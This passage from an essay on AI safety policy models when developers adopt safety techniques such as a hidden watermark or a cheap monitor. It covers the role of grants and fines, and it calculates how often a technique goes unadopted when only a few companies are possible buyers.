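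A development grant would not be enough to get the hidden mark used. Even if a funder paid for the test and all the engineering, switching on the finished feature would cost the developer $10 million. Ford and colleagues' water filter was always worth something to its maker, but a safety technique can have a negative private value. If a law led the developer to expect $25 million in fines for leaving the mark out, the developer's gain from including it would rise to $27 million and the mark's net private value to $15 million, so the developer would build it without a grant.

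Development grants therefore matter for techniques with a net private value between 0 and 10. From 5 to 10, a grant for the full-scale test is enough, because the developer will then pay for the rest. Below 5, a grant has to cover part of the engineering too. Funders can't easily tell which techniques fall between 0 and 10, because even the developer may not know how much a technique harms the product until it runs the test, and it has no duty to publish the result.

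### When only a few companies can say yes

The condition treats the developer as a single buyer who reads every paper and acts on the arithmetic. In practice there are only a few possible buyers, and each has its own models, staff and schedule. Suppose there are five developers and the cheap monitor passes the condition at two of them. At each of those two, there is an even chance that someone with authority reads the paper and trusts it, and a one in three chance that the team has room for it before the next release. The chance of adoption at either company is then one in six, and the chance that at least one of them adopts it is

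1 − (5/6)² = 0.31

A technique that is worth paying for at two companies would still go unadopted more than two times in three. In a market of a hundred firms, if the same proportion were willing to pay and each was as likely to adopt it, there would be forty willing firms and a chance above 99.9 per cent that at least one adopts it. The inventor of a safety technique has only a handful of companies to approach, while the inventor of a non-stick coating can be turned down by thirty manufacturers and still try another.

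This case matches the Darwinian sea model, in which fit, trust and timing decide which ideas survive. A bridge grant would not help the monitor, because the two companies were already willing to pay for it. A trusted contact at each company would raise its chance of adopting the monitor from one in six to one in three, and the chance that at least one company adopts it from 31 to 56 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the companies decide independently, but they watch one another. Anthropic, for example, adopted a version of the text watermark that Google already used. The first adoption gives other companies a tested example, so an outsider who persuades one developer may find it easier to persuade the next.
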